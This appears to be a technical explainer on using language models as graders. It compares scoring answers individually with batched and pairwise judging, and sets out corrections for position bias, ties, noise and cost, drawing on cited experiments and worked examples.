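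Scoring answers separately on a finer scale can also break ties. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, giving the judge one answer and one criterion in each prompt. The ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings, although they were not consistently more accurate. Training on the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger of the two judges.

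## Does grading each answer on its own solve the problem?

Grading each answer in its own prompt removes the effects of the batch, because the judge never sees the other answers or their grades. It also makes a judge less likely to reward style over substance. But other errors remain. Without another answer for comparison, a judge also often gives similar answers the same grade and is worse at picking the better of two ordinary answers.

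### What a separate prompt removes

Write *s* for the text that every prompt shares, such as the instructions, the scale and the question. If a judge grades the four Moon answers separately, the probability of the whole set of grades is

*p*(*g*<sub>A</sub> | *s*, A) × *p*(*g*<sub>B</sub> | *s*, B) × *p*(*g*<sub>C</sub> | *s*, C) × *p*(*g*<sub>D</sub> | *s*, D).

When a judge grades answers A to D in a batch, the probability of each grade for C can depend on the texts of A, B and D and the grades already given to A and B. When the judge grades C on its own, that probability depends only on C and the shared text, so it stays the same whatever the other answers are. This removes the effects of C's position in the batch, contrast with neighbouring answers and anchoring on earlier grades. The judge can still overlook the middle of a single long answer, and grades for several criteria can still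 influence each other if the judge gives them in the same reply.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured one of the effects that separate prompts prevent. Two Llama 3 models ranked three answers to the same question, then ranked them again after the researchers replaced one answer and left the other two in the same order. When the replaced answer came last, the two unchanged answers swapped ranks in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When it came first, they swapped in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. If each answer is scored individually, replacing one doesn't change the prompts for the other two, so only chance could reverse their order.

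Grading each answer on its own works only if the calls are independent. Each call needs a fresh conversation, because Grok-4.1-Fast graded student reports differently when earlier reports and grades remained in the conversation. The prompt also can't contain a stored score for the answer, because that score can influence the new one. All answers to a question need the same instructions, worked examples and reference answer, if there is one. Rewording the instructions can change individual verdicts, so if a developer edits the prompt halfway through a test, the grades from before and after the edit aren't comparable.

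Answers graded separately can still affect each other a little, because servers process several requests at once and this can change how numbers are rounded. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, these rounding differences changed 0.1–2.1% of decisions. Those prompts held 25 items each, so the rate may differ for prompts with a single item.

### Style and substance

Tripathi and colleagues' main experiment tested whether style influences judges more when they compare answers than when they score each one individually. Four open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, first judged pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing any facts, and asked the judges again. In the pairwise format, each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and the researchers combined the results.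 In the pointwise format, each judge scored every answer from 1 to 7 in a separate prompt.

The rewritten answer overturned the original preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only about 9% of comparisons based on individual scores. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were not consistently more resistant than the smaller ones. A changed preference is not necessarily a mistake, because a more confident or fuller explanation may be better for the reader.

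A second experiment used a stricter test of quality, with 400 prompts containing formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The researchers told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed these rules. When both answers followed every rule, individual scores tied in 85–93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties. When the researchers made some rule-breaking answers more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if the answer broke only one or two of its three rules, while the accuracy of individual scoring hardly changed.

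This weakness can distort a leaderboard. After the researchers made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, those models climbed considerably in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts. The ranking based on individual scores changed less.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar advantage for individual grading on answers designed to mislead, but pairwise comparison did better on ordinary ones. The misleading answers came from LLMBar-Adversarial, which has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks polished but doesn't. The ordinary answers came from MT-Bench and RewardBench's chat questions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference, first with individual scores and then with pairwise comparison.

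| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | RewardBench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52%, 36% | 52%, 61% | 76%, 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78%, 68% | 62%, 67% | 92%, 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83%, 78% | 55%, 68% | 89%, 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88%, 86% | 52%, 69% | 90%, 94% |

On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared the answers, so it must have favored the wrong ones. Scoring each answer on its own only brought it up to chance. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, the two formats differed by only six pairs out of 319.

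Ties may explain part of the loss on MT-Bench, where the judges gave whole-number scores. They explain much less on RewardBench, where the researchers made exact ties rare by weighting each possible score by its probability, and pairwise comparison still did 4 to 12 points better. A rival answer therefore seems to provide useful information unless it is designed to mislead. Joint scoring showed a similar benefit for translations and maths answers, but it lowered the ranking score on the adversarial RM-Bench.

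Jeong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts they checked by hand, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. In another case, the instruction asked for one example of artificial intelligence, and the judge preferred a broad list of applications to a single example about a robot vacuum cleaner. When it analysed the answers separately, it correctly identified that the list did not follow the instruction.

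The researchers turned this into a hybrid method, PRePair. The judge analyses each answer in a separate prompt, then reads both analyses and picks the better answer. On the misleading pairs, this raised accuracy from 36% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. When the judge wrote the same kind of analysis while seeing both answers, the two weaker models reached only 38% and 69%, so analysing the answers separately mattered more than the extra reasoning. On MT-Bench, PRePair was within about three points of ordinary pairwise comparison. It needs an extra call for each answer, but a developer can reuse the analysis whenever that answer is compared again.

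### The order of the options on the scale

A judge that sees only one answer still has to choose a grade from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested whether the order of that list affects the grade. Six open models graded texts from four data sets on a five-point scale, using a written description of each score. The researchers presented the scores in ten orders: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

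Suppose an answer deserves a 4. The 4 appears twice in each place across the ten orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each place twice. Because the same is true of every other score, an unbiased judge should choose each place 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers. The table shows the results for 400 news summaries, each graded on four criteria.

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
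|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last option nearly three times as often as the first. On a scale that runs from 1 to 5, as most do, a bias like this would tend to make a judge give high scores. Each answer's score still doesn't depend on the other answers, because the judge grades each one separately using the same list of options.

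Changing the temperature did not reduce the bias, and more reasoning did not reduce it reliably. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

The main remedy, balanced permutation, is to grade the answer once with each of the ten orders and average the scores. To separate the benefit of changing the order from that of averaging, the researchers also averaged ten grades made with the usual order. Balanced permutation agreed better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, raising the correlation by 0.018 to 0.083. In the other four, the difference was too small to be sure of. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating the usual order ten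 times gave 8%.

Switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top-scoring candidate on 15–41% of prompts with four candidates. Some of these changes probably come from ties. At temperature 0, repeated grades with one order are nearly identical, so several candidates can share the top whole-number score. Averaging over different orders separates them. Ties would also help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall bias, still changed its top candidate on 21–38% of prompts.

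If a prompt asks the judge to grade several criteria, their order affects the scores too. The effect was significant in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion tested, and changed one criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5. Grading one criterion per prompt removes this effect, but not the effect of the order of the scores.

### Ties and random noise

Individual grades often tie because the judge uses only a few points on the scale. Xie and Alanwar's four larger judges put 36–52% of social media comments on the fourth of five harm levels when grading them individually, but only 21–39% when grading them in batches. The extra ties partly explain why these judges separated hateful from harmless comments better in batches. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the written grade with an average of the five levels, weighted by the probability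 the judge assigned to each. A developer with access to these probabilities can therefore break many ties without putting the items in one prompt.

Repeated grades can also vary by chance. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models score 58 answers 50 times each, with one answer per prompt and the temperature set to 1. Random variation between runs made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. That share is high partly because nearly all the answers were good, so they differed little in quality. The margin of error for a single score was about ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

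Averaging *n* scores per answer reduces the margin for the difference between two answers' average scores to about 1.2 × √(2/*n*). For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.36 points, and detecting a gap of that size would take about 22 scores per answer.

A lower temperature makes scores steadier. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of five repeated scores averaged 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The average scores ranked the answers equally well at all three temperatures, but the answers came from three widely spaced levels of sycophancy, so the result is weak evidence about answers with similar levels.

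Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical grades. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports almost no variation between runs on structured physics questions. But when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essays six times, only about 10% of the marks were the same across runs. Two companies each hosted the model for three of the runs, and differences between their systems may explain some of the variation.

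Other judges score consistently even at temperature 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt from Khan Academy that scores one criterion per call. Scores from repeated calls agreed so closely that combining them added little. The judges repeated their wrong scores as reliably as their right ones, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

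### Strict judges and model updates

The essay audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* shows how much error can remain when judges grade each essay in a separate prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient of the 12 judges averaged 30 points above the human grades, and the strictest averaged 189 points below. The judges' correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlation would have missed the difference in leniency.

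If one judge grades every answer, being equally strict with all of them does not affect their ranking, but it can change many of the results when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were passed by human graders but failed by Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human grades, reduced that share to 10%. However, another 16% of all the essays were then passed by Nova Lite but had been failed by the human graders.

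A judge's strictness can change when the provider updates the model. All five version changes in the audit shifted the average grade. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, while moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. If an update happens partway through a test, answers graded in separate calls no longer all have the same judge. Developers can guard against this by fixing the model version and regrading a set of reference essays after any change. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100.

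### Is the individual verdict the right one?

When a judge gives an answer one verdict individually and another in a batch, the batch verdict is sometimes the correct one. Xie and Alanwar compared individual verdicts with the majority verdicts from fifteen batches. Where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of judge and task. In one of those four, it was right on 83% of the disputed items. In the other six combinations, the individual verdict did at least as well.

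Using more batches did not bring the batch verdict much closer to the individual verdict. Averaged over the five smaller judges, the verdict from a single batch differed from the individual verdict on 16.0% of items, and the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed on 12.6%.

Some of the disagreement came from a general change in strictness, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off to make each set of batches pass as many items as individual grading did. The individual verdict then differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, while a verdict from one more batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%. By this measure, grading an item alone gives a verdict about as far from the majority as grading it in a typical batch.

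Grading each answer on its own gives every answer the same context. A student's answer may still get the wrong grade, but not because of other answers in the prompt. Errors are also easier to study, because a developer can change one answer or instruction without affecting the grades of the others.

### What separate prompts cost

Individual grading repeats the instructions for every answer, but prompt caching can make this repetition much cheaper. The provider stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when another prompt begins with the same text. Xie and Alanwar compare the input costs of individual and batch grading with a formula in which *S* is the number of shared tokens, *L* the number of tokens per answer, *k* the batch size and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price.

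Suppose the shared text has 2,000 tokens, each answer has 300, a batch holds 25 answers and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The last column gives the cost in normally priced input tokens.

| Arrangement | Input cost per answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,300 |
| Individual, with cache | *cS* + *L* | 500 |
| Batch, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 380 |
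| Batch, with cache | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 308 |

Caching cuts the cost of individual grading by 78%, but each answer still costs (*c* − 1/*k*)*S* = 120 tokens more than in an uncached batch and *c*(1 − 1/*k*)*S* = 192 more than in a cached one. Cached individual grading would be cheaper than an uncached batch of fewer than ten answers, because 1/*k* would be larger than *c*. The relative difference shrinks as answers get longer. With 1,000-token answers, cached individual grading costs 1,200 tokens per answer, compared with 1,080 for an uncached batch.

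To get these savings, the developer has to put all the shared text, including the request for a grade, before the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI (from GPT-5.6 onwards) charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but they only cache a prompt's opening if it meets a minimum length. That minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so the 2,000 tokens in the example would be too few for some models. The question and the reference answer also change during a test, so only the general instructions are the same in every prompt.

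The formula leaves out output tokens and the one-time cost of storing the text in the cache. Output tokens matter little if the judge writes only a number. If the judge explains every grade at length, output may cost more than input with either method, and the choice between individual and batch grading then has less effect on the total bill.

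## If answers must share a prompt, which corrections work?

Swapping, shuffling and voting make verdicts steadier, but many decisions still depend on the batch. Training a judge to ignore order works better on search passages than on rival answers. An attention mask that blocks attention between answers removes nearly all of the dependence, but also any benefit from comparing them. Training and masking both require access to the model's weights.

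### Corrections that add few or no calls

An extra sentence in the prompt costs almost nothing, but warnings and step-by-step reasoning did not stop judges from anchoring on an earlier score.

A developer can also correct a general change in strictness by moving the cut-off so that batch grading passes as many items as individual grading does. When Xie and Alanwar did this, Gemma-4-E4B's majority verdict over fifteen batches differed from its individual verdict on 8.9% of harm decisions, down from 17.8%. For Qwen3-8B on short answers, the share fell only from 13.7% to 13.5%, because most of the changes there were specific to single items.

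Another correction is to measure how much a judge favours each slot and subtract that amount. This fails when the direction of the bias varies from item to item. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, had three unnamed models compare pairs of texts 12 times in each order. On one set of answers, one model was consistent on 37% of pairs, favoured the answer shown first on 30% and favoured the one shown second on 33%. Its average bias was close to zero, so there was almost nothing to subtract.

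Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, tested a correction of this kind on language models that rank 25 films for a user. It evened out how often films from each slot reached the top five, and it slightly improved the rankings. But when the same films were listed in different orders, the resulting rankings agreed much less than before, with Kendall's τ falling from 0.54 to 0.12 for a small Llama model.

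When a list is too long for one prompt, how a developer splits it also matters. A search engine's top 100 passages usually go into five batches in order, so the first batch holds ranks 1 to 20. Frohmann and colleagues assigned passages to the batches in turn, which gave every batch a mix of good and bad ones. This made grades from different batches easier to compare and raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.422. It did not improve stability, as the sets of passages kept after two shuffles had an overlap of 0.44 with either method.

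Smaller batches help a little. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and short-answer tasks, batches of 50 changed 12–23% of decisions compared with individual grading, and batches of five still changed 9–16%. Small batches can also cost more than individual grading. In the earlier cost example, cached individual grading was cheaper than any uncached batch of fewer than ten answers.

### Judging a pair in both orders

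For two answers, the usual correction is the two-order rule described earlier, which declares a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. This prevents a judge that always picks the first slot from producing a winner, but it doubles the number of calls and discards information.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences with simple algebra. The judge's verdict becomes a number from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let *q* be the judge's preference for answer A over answer D, and *b* its preference for the first slot. Then

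verdict with A first = *q* + *b*,

verdict with D first = −*q* + *b*.

The judge's preference, *q*, is half the difference between the two verdicts, and its position bias, *b*, is half their sum. Suppose the judge gives +2 when A comes first and 0, a tie, when D comes first. Then *q* = 1 and *b* = 1, so the judge prefers A. The tie rule discards this preference because A won only once. The calculation assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal. It is also inaccurate near the ends of the scale, because a verdict cannot exceed +2 even when a strong preference and a strong bias would add up to more.

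The tie rule discards more verdicts for some judges than for others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed, and so would become ties, on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Whether that helps depends on how the results are scored, since every tie is an error on a benchmark where one answer is always better. Soumik (2026), in a second paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested the rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted a tie as correct only if the human had also declared one. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

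If the judge reports probabilities, averaging them over both orders takes the same two calls and avoids most ties. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that this removes position bias by construction, because each answer appears once in each slot. In the RewardBench test described earlier, averaging probabilities was also much more accurate for a small Llama model than combining two written verdicts.

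Some recent judges may not need the swap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, and Soumik measured almost none in five slightly older models. But Soumik's test used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, so it is weak evidence about close answers that differ. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) found that swapping the order of two image edits reversed up to 60.9% of judges' decisions. Repeating the same prompt reversed only 1.0–10.5%, so chance does not explain the worst results.

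Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove effects that are the same in both orders, such as any tendency for a polished answer to make a plain one look weak.

### Repeating only the unstable comparisons

Swapping the order of two answers once leaves the pair undecided if the verdict changes with the order. More repeats can settle these pairs, but repeating every comparison a fixed number of times wastes calls on the easy ones. Vardasbi and colleagues used 24 calls per pair as their standard, 12 in each order, because accuracy stopped improving beyond that. They then looked for a rule for reaching the same verdict with fewer calls.

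Their rule starts with a round of two calls, one in each order. If one answer leads, the comparison ends. If the votes are tied, the judge sees both orders again, up to 12 times each. Suppose the judge picks whichever of A and D comes first in the first two rounds, so the score is 2–2. If it then picks A in both orders in the third round, A wins 4–2.

Stopping this early is usually safe because the judge's verdicts are nearly always consistent within at least one of the two orders. Across five data sets and three models, verdicts were mixed in both orders for only 0.7–6.3% of pairs. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that a judge gives consistent verdicts when the answer it prefers is in the slot it favours, and mixed verdicts only when that answer is in the other slot. Mixed verdicts in one order therefore suggest that the judge prefers the answer that wins in the other order.

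The table shows the average number of calls per pair. The second method also asks the judge how confident it is and uses the reply to limit the number of repeats.

| Material | Model | Stop at the first lead | With a confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | LLM-1 | 3.60 | 2.69 |
| Pairs of answers | LLM-2 | 3.33 | 2.59 |
| Pairs of answers | LLM-3 | 9.43 | 4.71 |
| Search passages | LLM-1 | 3.58 | 2.65 |
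| Search passages | LLM-2 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| Search passages | LLM-3 | 4.83 | 2.93 |

On average, the first method used 81% fewer calls than the fixed 24 and was just as accurate. The second used 87% fewer and was slightly less accurate. Both were clearly more accurate than a single swap.

The 87% is probably too high. The confidence limit has to be fitted on a tenth of the pairs, each judged 24 times. The paper states that its averages include those calls, but then every average would be at least 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.2, and five of the six are lower. With the fitting included, the second method would need about five calls per pair, roughly the same as the first. It would save more calls per pair on a large data set, where the fitting sample could be a much smaller share.

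Adaptive repetition also depends on some randomness in the judge's replies, and the experiments used a temperature of 0.1. A deterministic judge that picked the first slot both times would do so in every round, and the pair would still be tied after 24 calls. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest rotating the candidates to extend the method to longer lists, but they tested only pairs.

### Shuffling a batch and voting

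A batch of 25 has too many orders to try them all, so a developer shuffles it a few times and takes the majority verdict on each item. This averages out the effects of the item's slot and the order of its neighbours, because both change with every shuffle. But the item always has the same neighbours, so if they make the judge a little stricter on it in every order, they shift all the votes in the same direction and the majority verdict doesn't correct for it.

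Let *M* be the variance in an item's score that comes from the choice of neighbours, and *R* the variance that comes from slot and order. After averaging the scores from *m* shuffles, the variance from the context is

*M* + *R*/*m*.

Shuffling reduces only the second part, *R*. Suppose the context supplies 10% of the total variance, with *M* = 2 and *R* = 8 out of 100. Under the threshold model described earlier, with the cut-off at the median, 14.4% of decisions differ between two random batches. Nine shuffles of each batch reduce the context's variance from 10 to 2.9, but 8.0% of decisions still differ. Even with unlimited shuffles, 6.6% would differ.

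Xie and Alanwar measured this for their five smaller judges on harm and short answers. They randomly divided the answers into batches twice, had the judges grade each batch in nine orders, and compared the majority verdicts.

| Orders per batch | Share of the original flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Using nine orders took nine times as many calls but removed less than half of the flips, and 6.6–12.4% of decisions still differed between the two partitions. Voting is part of the problem because it counts a score just above the cut-off the same as one far above it. Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped only slightly, leaving 49–60% of the flips.

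A developer can avoid the fixed neighbours by drawing new batches for every round. The vote then averages over all three influences and gives the verdict the judge usually reaches in a batch, which may differ from the one it reaches when grading the item individually. As described earlier, the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from individual grading on 8.4–17.8% of items. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed that figure by at most 0.7 percentage points, so more rounds would not eliminate the difference.

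In an earlier experiment on Chinese comments near the cut-off, Xie and Alanwar averaged the probabilities from six batches, with each comment in three different slots. For four of the judges, 10–24% of decisions still differed from those made when grading comments individually.

Voting over new batches can still be worthwhile because it makes results more repeatable, and the batch verdict is sometimes the correct one. For search passages, Frohmann and colleagues found that averaging ten shuffles raised the overlap between the sets kept by the untrained Qwen3-4B from 0.44 to 0.71. But grading each item in fifteen batches of 25 takes 60 calls per 100 items, which removes most of the saving in calls.

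If all the answers to a question fit in one prompt, the judge always grades each answer alongside the same rivals. Only the order can vary, and shuffling covers that. The verdicts are still relative to that set of rivals, so adding a new model to the comparison can change them.

### Training a judge to ignore order

Voting repeats its cost for every item. Frohmann and colleagues instead train the model once so that its scores depend less on order. In each training step, the model scores the same batch in two random orders. For every item, let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the two scores, *a* their average and *y* a target score. Training reduces the loss

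loss = mean of (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *y*)² + *λ* × mean of [(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *a*)² + (*s*<sub>2</sub> − *a*)²]/2,

where both means run over the items in the batch.

The first term keeps the scores meaningful by pulling the score from the first order towards a target. By default, the target is the score that the same model gave the item before training, in a single order, so the method needs neither human labels nor a stronger model. The second term penalises any difference between the scores from the two orders. The weight *λ* sets how much this consistency counts. Frohmann and colleagues set *λ* to 5 for search passages and 1 for rival answers, choosing these values for ranking quality, not stability.

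Suppose a passage has a target of 2 and scores 2.4 in one order and 1.4 in the other. The first term is 0.4² = 0.16. The average score is 1.9, so the second term is 0.5² = 0.25. With *λ* = 5, the loss is 0.16 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.41. If both orders gave 2.4, the loss would be 0.16.

Both terms are necessary. Without the first, the model could minimize the loss by giving every item the same score, and in practice its scores do become consistent but meaningless. With *λ* = 0, the method is plain fine-tuning.

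The next table compares results for Qwen3-4B. The overlap column is for search passages, and higher overlap is better. The last column is for rival answers. It shows how often two orders produced a different chosen or rejected answer for preference data, so lower is better.

| Method | Overlap of kept passages | Chosen/rejected pair changed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.439 | 87.7% |
| No training, average of ten shuffles | 0.707 | 63.6% |
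| Plain fine-tuning | 0.656 | 86.9% |
| Targets averaged over ten shuffles | 0.743 | 72.4% |
| Shuffled training prompts, no penalty | 0.760 | 70.7% |
| Order-consistency training | 0.835 | 66.1% |

The five trained versions that Frohmann and colleagues compared ranked passages almost equally well, so the extra stability did not reduce ranking quality. On passages, one call to the order-consistent model was steadier than ten calls to the untrained one. On rival answers, ten calls to the untrained model were slightly steadier, and the trained model still changed its choice of best answer, worst answer or both about two thirds of the time. Small shifts among close answers are enough to cause such a change.

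The training also made the model less sensitive to changes in the other items in the prompt, even though the two orders in each training step always contained the same items. Replacing one of the 100 passages changed the top ten for 36% of queries, compared with 65% after plain fine-tuning. The training did not remove the model's sensitivity to renamed item labels, which needed a separate penalty of the same kind.

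The method requires a model whose weights the developer can train, which excludes most commercial judges. The experiments also did not test whether training would reduce the influence of a judge's earlier grades on its later ones, because the model never read its own earlier grades.

### Hiding the answers from each other

An attention mask can block the influence of other answers, which training only reduces. Normally a token can attend to all earlier text, including other answers. In Bito and colleagues' system, InvariRank, a token in a candidate can attend only to the shared instructions and to earlier tokens of the same candidate.

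The model also encodes how far each token is from the instructions, so the mask alone is not enough. InvariRank therefore restarts the position numbers for each answer. With 200 tokens of shared text, a first answer of 80 tokens has positions 201 to 280. A second answer of 10 tokens would normally have positions 281 to 290, but InvariRank gives it 201 to 210. The model then computes each answer's score from the same text at the same distance, wherever the answer appears in the prompt. Apart from rounding, each score is the same as if the model had graded that answer alone, but a single pass scores the whole list.

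The researchers trained models this way to rank films and books, and compared them with ordinary fine-tuning. For a small Llama model on films, the agreement between rankings from different orders was:

| Version | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.886 |
| Restarted positions only | 0.539 |
| Mask only | 0.919 |
| Mask and restarted positions | 0.988 |

Restarting the positions without the mask made the results worse, perhaps because the model could still attend to all the candidates but could no longer easily distinguish them.

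Masking improved stability but lowered nDCG@10 by 0.02 to 0.05 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, across two models and two data sets. Bito and colleagues suggest that hiding the candidates from each other discards useful comparisons. A masked model can still rank candidates by their scores, but it cannot use answer A to detect what answer C leaves out.

The loss depends on the task. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) applied the same idea to models that choose one of several actions. Reordering the options changed 7–18% of choices with ordinary attention and 0.1–1.2% with the mask. Accuracy on the main test was 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points higher with the mask, while on unfamiliar data the differences were small and went both ways. Amit trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Letting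 the model compare options seems to have mattered little for these choices, but in Frohmann and colleagues' tests it considerably improved rankings of maths answers.

None of these experiments involved an LLM judge that writes out its grades. For such a judge, the mask would also have to cover the reply, so that each grade depends only on the instructions and the answer being graded. Otherwise the judge could still read its earlier grades. Users of a commercial API cannot change the attention mask, but they can get the same independence by sending each answer in its own prompt.

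### A test that needs no labels

Developers who still want to batch answers can measure how much batching changes the grades without knowing the correct ones. Xie and Alanwar recommend comparing batched grades with individual grades and with grades from other batches, then comparing those differences with the effect of a harmless edit, such as renaming the item labels.

Suppose a developer wants to mark a large set of unrelated student answers as pass or fail, in batches of 25. The test uses a random sample of 400 and has four steps:

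1. Grade each answer in its own prompt.
2. Divide the answers into 16 random batches and grade those.
3. Grade the same 16 batches again with new labels, such as "m1" instead of "c1".
4. Divide the answers into 16 new random batches and grade those.

This takes 400 + 3 × 16 = 448 calls. Here are some invented results:

| Comparison | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| First batches, original and renamed labels | 16 (4%) |
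| First batches and second batches | 52 (13%) |
| Individual grading and first batches | 60 (15%) |
| Individual grading and second batches | 56 (14%) |

New batches changed 13% of decisions and new labels changed 4%, so the choice and order of answers in a batch account for about nine points beyond the effect of a trivial edit. If ten answers changed in both comparisons, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points, for a range of roughly 6 to 12 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because answers in the same batch are not independent.

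The developer can use the direction of the changes to decide which correction to try. If 45 of the 60 answers in the third row went from pass to fail and 15 went from fail to pass, batch grading is stricter overall, and a new cut-off might remove about half of the difference. If the split were 30 to 30, a new cut-off would not help. The developer could then average the grades from several batches, use a different judge or grade the answers individually.

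The test needs small changes in some cases. If the judge can give different replies to the same prompt, repeating one set of prompts unchanged shows how many decisions flip by chance. If the items are rival answers that must stay together, each batch in the second set should contain the same answers in a new order. If only the winner matters, the developer should count changed winners instead of changed grades.

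The test also lets a person see which method was right more often by grading only the 60 answers on which individual grading and the first batches disagree, instead of all 400.
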